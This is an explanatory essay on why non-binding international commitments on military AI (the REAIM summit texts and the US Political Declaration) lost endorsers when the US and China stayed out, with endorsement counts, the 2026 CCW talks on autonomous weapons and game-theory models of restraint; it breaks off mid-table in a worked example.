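# Why voluntary international commitments on military AI lose force when the strongest states stay out

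## What have states promised about military AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as identifying targets in drone footage or planning supplies. Since 2023, groups of states have endorsed several sets of legally non-binding principles for using it responsibly. In February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the newest set, and fewer states endorsed it than had endorsed the 2024 set.

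One explanation for why these promises erode is that a state loses more by restraining itself when its strongest rivals don't. An army that spends months testing a targeting program falls behind a rival that skips the tests, and a powerful rival can do more with that lead than a weak one. Whether this explanation holds depends partly on what states promised, since a promise that requires no restraint doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

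The promises cover much more than autonomous weapons. In the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, "military AI capabilities" include weapons as well as programs that advise commanders, merge intelligence data or run payroll, as Steene and Jenks explain in their 2023 commentary of the same name. (Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the Declaration.) Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, cites Ukraine and Gaza as evidence that such systems are already used in war. A lethal autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so the person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A drone does not meet this definition if a remote operator decides when it fires. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI (News,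 *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or a company that no court or treaty body can enforce. States endorse such a text but do not ratify it. A state can defect by staying out and never endorsing the text, by withdrawing its endorsement, or by breaching a promise it still professes. A state that endorsed the 2023 principles but declined those of 2026 has stayed out of the newer text, and its older endorsement stands until it renounces it. The danger in all three kinds of defection is a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their standards in response to one another until all of them are below the level each would have preferred.

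### The four texts

Three of the four main texts come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña in February 2026. Middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain organized the summits. These states can convene others but do not lead in military AI. The leading states in military AI capability are chiefly the United States and China.

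The Call to Action of REAIM (2023) has 25 paragraphs, and few of them would change what an army does. In many, the endorsers only recognise, acknowledge or stress a point. Their firmest promise is to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI. They also invite states to write national frameworks and strategies, to train personnel in what the systems can and cannot do, and to exchange lessons. Paragraph 8 bears most on rivalry. In it, the endorsers recognise that adopting AI too late may bring a military disadvantage, and that adopting it too early, without enough research and testing, may cause inadvertent harm. The fear of falling behind was therefore present from the first text, and the endorsers did not rank it against the fear of accidents.

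The United States unveiled its Political Declaration at the same summit. It is shorter than the Call to Action and more demanding, at least in its wording. Endorsing states "will" implement ten measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI. Senior officials must oversee systems with high-consequence applications. A military's own staff must be able to audit the methods and data behind a system. Users need enough training to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without thinking. Each system should have an explicit, well-defined use, and the military should test it within that use for as long as it is in service. Systems should have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off one that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" on how they are implementing these measures.

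That is the November 2023 version. The February draft, which the trade publication Inside Unmanned Systems set out point by point, was stronger in places. One clause would have had states keep human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes the loss of that clause to the many states that did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. He regards the other changes as minor or as improvements. One certainly was an improvement, since methods must now be transparent to defence staff as well as auditable. But the final text also weakened or dropped other provisions. The draft called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the final text omits. In the draft, states were to build systems that they could disengage or deactivate, but the final text mentions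 deactivation only as an example of a safeguard. It also omits a line about how to apply the practices to exports.

No state other than the United States had publicly endorsed the draft, but dozens endorsed the weaker revision within a few months. In Depp's account of the nuclear clause, American diplomats gave up content to win endorsers, not out of fear of a rival. Some of the objections came from states with no nuclear weapons.

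REAIM's Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) repeats the nuclear sentence almost word for word, but adds "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which partly answers the objection Depp describes. The Blueprint's endorsers also acknowledge that responsibility can never pass to machines, and that appropriate human involvement must remain, including human judgement and control over the use of force. On testing, they commit only to further discussions about measures such as test protocols and continuous monitoring, not to the measures themselves. In paragraph 12, they stress that work on responsible AI can go on in parallel with research and innovation and does not hamper them.

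REAIM's Pathways to Action, endorsed in A Coruña, is the most practical of the summit texts. Its endorsers said they were "convinced that the time has come to take steps towards operationalization". They invite states to train operators before a system enters service, write testing into procurement rules, review AI-enabled weapons for legality, keep audit trails, report incidents and set clear chains of command. They also suggest that each defence establishment could appoint a chief responsible AI officer or equivalent. Between states, they propose to share information on national policies and oversight, hold joint exercises, explore visits to one another's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

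The Pathways document is more practical than the Blueprint but not stronger. It omits the Blueprint's nuclear clause and its words about human control over the use of force. Its endorsers instead hold that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it, with a degree of human involvement that varies with the operational context, the function and even the operator's fatigue. The verb is also weaker than in the Declaration. Endorsers of the Declaration "will" implement its measures, while endorsers of the Pathways "invite all stakeholders, as applicable," to act.

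### What the promises would cost

Some of these provisions repeat obligations that states already have. International humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, obliges every party to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. All four texts include promises to comply with that law. Steene and Jenks state explicitly that the Declaration neither adds to nor alters a state's legal obligations. A state therefore gives up nothing by repeating these promises, and a rival that stays out is still bound by the same law. Seminars and dialogues require little more of a state.

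Other provisions have military benefits that offset part of the burden of following them. Commanders want crews who understand their equipment and data that an enemy has not poisoned, whether or not a summit recommends them. Armies neglect training and data security under pressure, but a rival's neglect gives them little reason to do the same.

The burdensome provisions are the ones that take time or reveal information. Suppose two armies each update their drone-recognition software every two weeks, and one of them tests every version for a week before fielding it. That army spends half of each cycle fighting with software it could already have replaced. Its drones probably make fewer mistakes as well, so the net disadvantage may be small, but the army sees the delay immediately and never sees the accidents that testing prevented. Senior review also causes delay. Steene and Jenks cite the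 American rule that autonomous weapons, with specified exceptions, must pass a senior-level review before formal development and again before fielding. Human judgement takes time too. Pearson notes that AI can now propose or execute strikes in seconds, and an officer who seriously weighs each proposal will take longer. Openness about oversight helps allies cooperate, but it may also show an adversary what a system cannot do.

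A state that follows these provisions is at a military disadvantage against rivals that don't. That disadvantage would be close to zero if every state kept the same promise.

The drafters made the commitments easier to accept by adding qualifiers. The Pathways document, for example, invites states to undertake confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". These include sharing "appropriate information" about national policies and oversight, "where consistent with national security", so a government that shared nothing could still claim to have followed the recommendation. Visits to facilities are subject to the same security proviso and must also be "feasible". States need only "consider" risk assessments before deployment.

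Reasonable arguments support some of this wording. Steene and Jenks point out that "appropriate" lets a military match its testing to the consequences of failure, and payroll software does not need the same testing as a missile. They defend "relevant" personnel on similar grounds, since not every soldier needs training on every system. That defence works for the Declaration's measures on testing and training, but not for a security exception, because a state that wants to withhold information decides for itself whether the exception applies.

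Qualifiers this loose make a breach very hard to prove, because the endorser decides what was appropriate. They also weaken the claim that the burden of commitments drives states away. If a state can endorse the Pathways and change almost nothing, a rival's absence gives it little reason to stay out. Either endorsement carries a burden that the wording does not show, such as an expectation of stricter rules to come, or the leading states had other reasons for not endorsing.

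The four texts also lack inspection procedures, and none makes one state's promise depend on what its rivals do. A state that endorses them and is left exposed therefore has no agreed way to suspend its restraint temporarily. It can interpret the qualifiers loosely or leave.

### What the Global Commission proposed

States had a more ambitious list in front of them in A Coruña. The Dutch government had launched a Global Commission on REAIM at the first summit, with members from AI research, military strategy, law and ethics, and its final report, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), contains five core recommendations:

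1. Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law.
2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons stays under human control.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, with rigorous testing.
4. Establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society.
5. Build a central network of experts to spread knowledge.

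In paragraph 4 of the Pathways, the endorsers "take note" of the report, a phrase diplomats use to avoid committing themselves. Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu reviewed the document paragraph by paragraph in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). They found that it incorporates the recommendations on law and on national policies, which states could carry out at home on their own terms, and omits the other three, which would have required a joint institution or a binding agreement.

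Harjani and Liu suggest that states were wary of the expense of the two institutions. That is plausible, though the endorsers do favour regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which amount to a loose version of the expert network without the centre. They also address "upcoming REAIM hosts", but the summit closed without any indication that there would be another, whereas the Commission had wanted a yearly meeting to grow into a permanent body.

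The nuclear omission is harder to explain. Harjani and Liu find it unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states want no conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, and they note that all of those states opposed or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear risk. This explains why a binding rule failed, but not why a non-binding sentence was left out. The United States had proposed the sentence in 2023 and had endorsed the Blueprint, which contains it, and Depp quotes a joint statement in which the United States, Britain and France promise to keep this kind of human control. GC REAIM's members also accept, under the heading "legally binding", that states might proceed through national policy declarations instead. The endorsers in A Coruña could therefore have included a non-binding nuclear clause on terms that several nuclear powers had already accepted.

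### Why the texts are not treaties

Governments choose non-binding texts partly because they are quick. The Declaration went from an American draft to a version with some thirty endorsers in under nine months. A minister can endorse such a document immediately, while a treaty usually needs ratification at home, which in the United States takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Non-binding texts are also easy to revise, and the Declaration's endorsers promise to refine its measures or add others as they see fit. They are easy to leave too, because a new government is not legally bound by its predecessor's endorsement.

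The United States had another reason not to seek a treaty. The American Society of International Law's note *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) describes the American approach as one that leaves militaries flexible and implies that existing law already regulates AI adequately, which would make a treaty unnecessary at best. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, called the aim "responsible speed". An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, described the declaration's February draft as "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

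The treaty talks they preferred take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks cover only lethal autonomous weapon systems, while REAIM covers a wider range of military software. But many CCW parties want stronger commitments, with outright prohibitions on some weapons and enforceable limits on others. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal group of governmental experts followed in 2016. By 2023 the experts still had not agreed on a definition of the weapons they were discussing.

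The main reason is that the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, around 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The conference agreed on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument but left its legal nature open. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

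A single state can block a text in Geneva, but any text adopted there at least has the strongest states' consent. REAIM has the opposite weakness. States that objected in A Coruña could only decline to endorse, and the others went ahead without them. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, and neither leading state is among them.

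## Which states backed the promises, and which stayed out?

The two leading states, the United States and China, both endorsed the first REAIM text in 2023. The United States endorsed the second in 2024 but China did not, and neither endorsed the third in 2026. Russia has endorsed none of them. Other governments' choices are harder to follow, partly because the totals in press reports differ from one another and from the hosts' own lists.

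### From The Hague to A Coruña

DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the first summit to 2021, when the Dutch parliament passed a motion asking ministers to pursue a treaty on autonomous weapons. The summit instead ended on 16 February 2023 with the non-binding Call to Action. That day the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published a list of 57 endorsers, including the United States and China. According to Courthouse News, another 20 countries attended without endorsing, so roughly three in four of the countries present backed the text.

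China did not join the next text, the US-led Political Declaration. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post in November 2023 that 45 countries had joined, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. By March 2024 it had 54 endorsers, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The State Department brought 161 participants from 60 countries to that meeting, and the endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. At this stage the American government was recruiting other states as well as endorsing texts itself.

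In September 2024, 96 countries, including the United States and China, sent government representatives to the Seoul summit, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* (2024). The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) lists 61 states as supporters of the Blueprint, a little under two thirds of those attending. China did not endorse it. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

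The 2024 Seoul list had four more endorsers than the Dutch list even though China had left, so at least five of the Seoul endorsers must have been new.

The three host governments then spent much of 2025 consulting other states region by region, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who attended all five sessions, notes in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) that the United States joined the June session for Europe and North America. The summit was postponed from the second half of 2025 to 4 and 5 February 2026.

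In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the Pathways on the closing day, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*. Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among them. By 26 February the number had reached 40, according to the RSIS commentary. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's own list, which is headed "As of today" but undated, has 45 names.

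### Why the published totals differ

The counts differ mostly because of timing, since all three texts stayed open to later endorsers in some way. The endorsers of the Call to Action ended it by inviting "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, those of the Blueprint invited further states, and Spain kept adding names after its summit. A total is therefore correct only for a particular day. HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) gives "more than 40 states", which fits neither the closing-day figure nor RSIS's but is consistent with the later list.

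The size of the fall depends on when endorsers are counted. The Dutch list dates from the last day of its summit, and the South Korean figure from two days after. The nearest equivalent for A Coruña is 35, which is 43 percent below Seoul's 61. Spain's later figure of 45 is only 26 percent below Seoul's, but that comparison understates the fall because it allows states extra time to endorse the Pathways but not the Blueprint. On either count, the Pathways has fewer endorsers than both of its predecessors.

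DutchNews rounded the number of endorsers in 2023 to 60, but the official list has 57. Other outlets wrote "around 60" for both of the first two summits, which hides the small rise between them. The Straits Times story also conflates the two summits, saying that about 60 nations, "excluding China but including the US", endorsed a blueprint at The Hague and Seoul. That is right only for Seoul. An earlier Reuters report by Lee, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, correctly includes China among the 2023 endorsers.

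The 85 countries reported in the press as attending may include international organisations. The figure resembles the "some 85 delegations" in *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), from the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa. But the Spanish foreign ministry's press release, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), refers to "more than 80 delegations from countries and international organisations". If some of the 85 were organisations, fewer than 85 states attended, and the share of them that endorsed the commitments was somewhat higher than 35 out of 85.

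Attendance is not a good predictor of endorsement either. During the summit, the Spanish defence minister, Margarita Robles, met her counterparts from Bolivia, Cape Verde, Kenya, North Macedonia and Mauritania, but only Kenya is on Spain's list of endorsing countries.

### Who left and who joined

South Korea's announcement gives the number of states that endorsed the Blueprint but doesn't name them, so the change between 2024 and 2026 can only be partly traced. If 61 states endorsed in Seoul and 45 in A Coruña, at least 16 of the Seoul endorsers did not endorse in A Coruña, and more if any of the 45 had not endorsed in Seoul. Ukraine, France, Germany and Britain endorsed both times.

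The 2023 and 2026 lists do have names, and comparing them shows far more movement than the drop from 57 to 45 would suggest.

| | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed in 2023 and 2026 | 33 | Armenia, Australia, Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Chile, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ecuador, Finland, France, Georgia, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Malta, Morocco, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, United Kingdom |
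| Endorsed in 2023, not in 2026 | 24 | Azerbaijan, China, El Salvador, Estonia, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Latvia, Lithuania, Malaysia, Moldova, Mongolia, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Palestine, Poland, Qatar, Rwanda, Serbia, Slovakia, Tunisia, United States, Yemen, Zimbabwe |
| Endorsed in 2026, not in 2023 | 12 | Albania, Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Pakistan, Panama, Philippines, Senegal, Ukraine |

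The table leaves out any state that endorsed only in 2024. At least one of the 12 newcomers in 2026, Ukraine, was not new to REAIM because it had already endorsed the Blueprint. Austria had been working on the American Declaration since early 2024.

More than two fifths of the 2023 endorsers are absent from the 2026 list. Support held up best in the European Union, where 24 of the 27 members endorsed in 2023 and 22 in 2026. Austria, Hungary and Ireland joined, while Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia dropped out. Outside the EU, the number of endorsers fell from 33 to 23. EU members now make up almost half of the list, a narrower base for principles that the sponsors intend to be global.

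Of the eight Arab endorsers in 2023, only Morocco remains. The number of African endorsers stayed at four, but Ghana, Kenya and Senegal replaced Rwanda, Tunisia and Zimbabwe.

Eight NATO members that endorsed the 2023 text did not endorse the 2026 one: the United States, the three Baltic states, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Several of these border Russia, but so do Norway and Finland, which endorsed both texts, and Ukraine, which is fighting Russia and endorsed the 2026 text.

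China, France, Britain and the United States were the only nuclear-armed states to endorse the Call to Action. Three nuclear-armed states endorsed the Pathways, namely France, Britain and Pakistan. Pakistan and Kenya, neither of which was on the 2023 list, had each co-hosted a different 2025 consultation.

Many states that did not endorse the Blueprint kept coming to the regional consultations although they disagreed with its content, and Afina concludes that declining to endorse did not necessarily reflect a lack of political will to engage. This is weak evidence about the 24 states that have left since 2023, because it concerns states that abstained in 2024 and the consultations took place before A Coruña. Still, it is a reason to read the lists of endorsers as records of which states accepted a given text, not of which states care about the subject.

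### Votes at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly. They sponsored resolutions 79/239 and 80/58, which the Assembly adopted in 2024 and 2025. Both concern AI in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security. In the second, the Assembly called for a three-day informal exchange among states in Geneva in June 2026. Such resolutions are non-binding recommendations, and the Assembly can adopt them over the objections of any great power because each member state has one vote and none has a veto. Their adoption therefore does not show that Washington, Moscow or Beijing agreed with them.

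Positions are clearer on nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state supported resolution 80/23, the 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear risk. The United States, Russia and China all withheld support, although the RSIS commentary does not separate votes against from abstentions. So did France, Britain and Pakistan, the three nuclear powers that endorsed the Pathways a few months later. A government can therefore back general principles on military AI and still decline to support a text that concerns its own arsenal.

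Autonomous weapons have drawn the largest majority. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument on such weapons. Anews quotes the figure from a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross. All 193 UN members sit on the committee, so 30 voted against, abstained or were absent. The total does not show how the United States, Russia and China voted. A month later, in Geneva, the CCW's consensus rule required the United States and Russia to take a position.

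### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW held their seventh review conference from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, when he leaves office.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that the CCW parties open negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to a Reuters count cited by Khaama Press. That is well short of the 163 in the First Committee, but the CCW has only 128 parties, and the First Committee called for "an instrument" without specifying whether it would be binding. If all 100 were CCW parties, they made up about 78 percent of the membership, close to the 84 percent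 of UN members that voted in favour in October.

The three named opponents were the United States, Russia and Israel. Advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction during the week, according to the Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The AP also reported that Russia and the United States, like other leading developers of AI weapons, want fewer limits on building them. Neither report names China among the opponents.

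The consensus rule decided the outcome because it gives states that are content without a treaty a stronger bargaining position. They lose nothing if the talks fail, so they can wait, while states that want a treaty have to accept weaker wording or get no agreement. Any text that is adopted must therefore be acceptable to the least willing state.

The two-year mandate agreed in Geneva kept the verb "elaborate". The expert group will elaborate an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

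The officials in charge were more positive. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thorneycroft, pointed out that the parties had discussed these weapons for more than ten years before agreeing to start drawing up an international instrument on them. The experts now have an agreed task with a deadline, which they did not have when their talks began. But the consensus rule will apply again when they report, so any state that opposed binding rules in 2026 can block them in 2028. A protocol would also bind only the states that chose to join it.

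Procedural disagreements also kept the conference from its ordinary business of reviewing how the parties implement the existing convention. Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said she was disappointed, given the growing number of conflicts and civilian casualties. She urged governments to begin work on the new mandate the following Monday.

Of the seven states behind the failed proposal, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed REAIM's Pathways, while Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are on neither the 2023 nor the 2026 list of endorsers. The states that stayed out in A Coruña therefore include both strong supporters of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and its best-armed opponents.

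## Why can one powerful state's exit undo other states' restraint?

At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions on military AI but don't want to limit themselves while their adversaries go without limits, The Straits Times reported. The phrase comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The prisoner's dilemma describes well why states find restraint hard, but it does not explain why one state's exit would lead others to follow, which a slightly different game explains better.

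### The prisoner's dilemma

In the story that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Whatever the other robber does, each is better off confessing. So both confess, and both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it on two colleagues in 1950 while studying military strategy at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute.

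Two rival states can take the place of the robbers. Each can either restrain its military AI, for example by testing every system before use, or race. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff to the state choosing the row, and the second is its rival's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Race** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival shows restraint, a state gets 3 for doing the same and 5 for racing. If the rival races, the state gets 0 for restraint and 1 for racing. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. The outcome of a single round depends only on the order of the four payoffs, where exploiting a restrained rival is best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual racing, and restraining alone.

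This is the bind that Brekelmans described, but it doesn't explain how one state's exit could undo another's restraint. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a state's best choice is to race whatever its rival does, so a state that reasons this way was never restrained. Mark Tsagas, in The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026), applies the prisoner's dilemma to A Coruña and sees "little doubt" that the American and Chinese refusals fed other countries' hesitancy. He may be right about the hesitancy, but the single-round dilemma doesn't explain it.

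### The assurance game

Swapping the 5 and the 3 makes each state prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead of a restrained rival, which turns this into a different kind of game.

| Assurance game | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In an assurance game, each state does best by matching its rival's choice, whether that is restraint or racing. Both outcomes are stable because neither state can gain by changing its choice alone, but both states prefer mutual restraint. The game is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's fable about hunters who can catch a stag only together.

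In this game, a state needs enough confidence that its rival will show restraint. If p is the probability it assigns to that, restraint has an average payoff of 5p, and racing has an average payoff of 3p + 1(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good when 5p is at least 2p + 1, that is, when p is at least one third. If a lone restrained state would suffer a serious defeat, so that its payoff is −5 instead of 0, p must be at least 75 percent. A higher exposure cost (the military disadvantage that a restrained state suffers from unrestrained rivals) therefore makes a state harder to reassure, even though it still likes mutual restraint best.

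In this setting, a public exit can undo another state's restraint. If a state has been holding back because it saw an 80 percent chance that its rival would too, and the rival then renounces restraint, that estimate drops to nearly zero. Restraint is then no longer the state's best choice, even though it has not become greedier or changed its mind about accidents.

In his own speech that day, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (2026), the minister said that "everything starts with trust", including trust between states, and did not mention the prisoner's dilemma. His advice suits an assurance game. Trust does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains 5 by racing and only 3 by restraining itself.

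If military AI resembles an assurance game, sharing information about national oversight, visiting one another's facilities and talking regularly might be enough, because states only need to convince each other of something they all want. If it resembles a prisoner's dilemma, talk won't change the result, and states need penalties or an enforceable contract. The REAIM Pathways contains many measures of the first kind but no penalties or enforceable contracts.

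Some past cases look like failed assurance, in which states that would have preferred mutual restraint armed because they feared each other. Scharre (2021) notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. The result was more suffering on both sides and no significant military advantage for either. If both governments had known that in advance, neither would have had much temptation to go first. Whether military AI fits this pattern probably depends on the system. A state has little to gain from being the only one to use untested targeting software if it expects the software mostly to hit the wrong things, but a great deal to gain if it expects to win a war with it.

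The economist Thomas Schelling thought that one game could easily turn into the other. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), he notes that a man may prefer to carry a weapon if everybody else does but not if nobody else does, which makes the choice an assurance game, and he asks whether the same is true of nations and nuclear weapons. He adds that the risks of being armed depend on whether others can see the weapon, so visibility may change the payoffs and create a prisoner's dilemma. He suggests that reliable checks for weapons could help even where nobody can ban them.

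### What repetition changes

States also meet more than once, which can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two states play repeatedly for the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with no known last round. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives the next round relative to the present one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that d can also stand for the probability of a next round, which is why theorists call it the "shadow of the future".

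Suppose that each state restrains until the other races, and from then on races forever. A state that keeps restraining gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

A state that races gets 5 once, and then 1 in every later round, because its rival has stopped restraining. That is worth

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Restraint is at least as good if 3/(1 − d) is at least 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, and so

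d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what a state gains by cheating once, and the bottom is the cheater's payoff minus the payoff after trust has collapsed. A state that values the next round at least half as much as the present one has no reason to cheat.

That result assumes that the rival notices at once. Suppose that cheating goes unseen for L rounds, so that the cheater collects 5 in each of them before the punishment starts. Cheating is then worth

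5(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + d^L/(1 − d).

Comparing this with 3/(1 − d) and multiplying by (1 − d) as before gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^L, so d^L must be at least 0.5. With L = 1 this is the earlier condition. With four unseen rounds, d must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84, and with twelve it must be at least about 0.94. A government that expects to be out of office in a few years may well have a lower d than that, although it would have passed the original test easily.

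Concealment is a particular problem for software because, as Scharre points out, nobody can count AI systems as they count ships or ballistic missiles. The formula shows that two governments that would keep a promise they can verify may break one they can't, even if their payoffs and patience are the same in both cases.

Under the formula, a powerful state also has less reason to keep a promise than a weak one. A leading state may do rather well when no state shows restraint, because it has the best engineers and the most money. If its payoff from mutual racing is 2.5 instead of 1, its condition becomes d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If it would get 3 or more from mutual racing, no amount of patience is enough, because it loses nothing when the agreement ends.

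Even where the condition holds, repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. The folk theorem, a result in game theory, shows that a repeated dilemma has stable outcomes with any amount of cooperation, from none to total. Two states that have always raced can keep racing, because racing is each one's best response to the other's racing.

The outcome also depends on how states respond to a breach. The strategy in the calculation, which theorists call GRIM, ends cooperation permanently after one breach. A more lenient one, Tit for Tat, begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, so cooperation can resume. Tit for Tat won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, though it came fourteenth out of fifty in a similar tournament in 2005. The REAIM texts have no procedure like Tit for Tat, and renouncing one of them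 is closer to GRIM.

If state B responds to state A's racing by racing too, it punishes A but also exposes state C, which has done nothing wrong. Retaliation can therefore undermine an agreement among more than two states, even though it sustains one between two.

### Thresholds

Schelling's essay is about such larger groups. He begins with hockey players, who in 1969 mostly played without helmets. One player told Newsweek that playing without one was foolish, that he did it because the other players did, and that nobody would mind a rule requiring helmets. Many players feared an exposure cost, believing that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage.

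For situations like this, Schelling defines k as the size of the smallest group that gains by restraining itself while everyone else carries on as before. k depends on different things in different cases. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to spread the cost, and others who use the light for free do them no harm. For whalers who want to ration their catch, the number of ships outside the agreement is crucial. Once enough of those ships hunt without limit, no group of restrained whalers, however large, gains from its restraint.

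Some promises about military AI hold up when a rival stays out, and others don't. States that share expertise on training operators still benefit if a rival doesn't join. Slowing down the use of a weapon is more like limiting whaling, where a holdout can undo the others' restraint, and the result is perhaps worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of disarmament, in which a single holdout can leave the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated, because it can now subjugate them.

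Participants also differ in how many others they need to see showing restraint before they will do the same. Schelling asks, for any given number who show restraint, how many people would want to if they saw that number doing so. If the answer is smaller than the number who now do, some will stop, and their stopping will lead others to stop, until the two numbers match. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) calls the number of others each person needs to see a threshold, and shows that the outcome can depend heavily on the exact mix of thresholds. In its example of a crowd of 100, one person will riot unprompted, another will join if one person is rioting, a third needs two, and so on up to 99. All 100 riot. If the person who needs one other is replaced by someone who needs two, the instigator breaks a window and nobody follows. A newspaper would describe the first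 crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens, though they differ in only one person's threshold.

A state's exit threshold is the share of total military capability that unrestrained states can hold before it gives up its own restraint.

### A worked cascade

An illustration with invented numbers shows how thresholds turn one exit into several. Five states, A to E, hold all the world's military AI capability between them. Each restrains itself as long as

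r ≥ 1 + eU.

In this condition, r is the benefit a state gets from its own restraint, such as fewer accidents. The 1 is what a state loses through restraint even if every other state is restrained too. U is the share of capability held by other, unrestrained states, and e, the exposure cost, is how much each unit of that share harms the state. Rearranging the condition gives the exit threshold, (r − 1)/e. Let e be 10.

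| State | Share of capability | Benefit from restraint, r | Exit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 2 | 10% |
| B | 30% | 3 | 20% |
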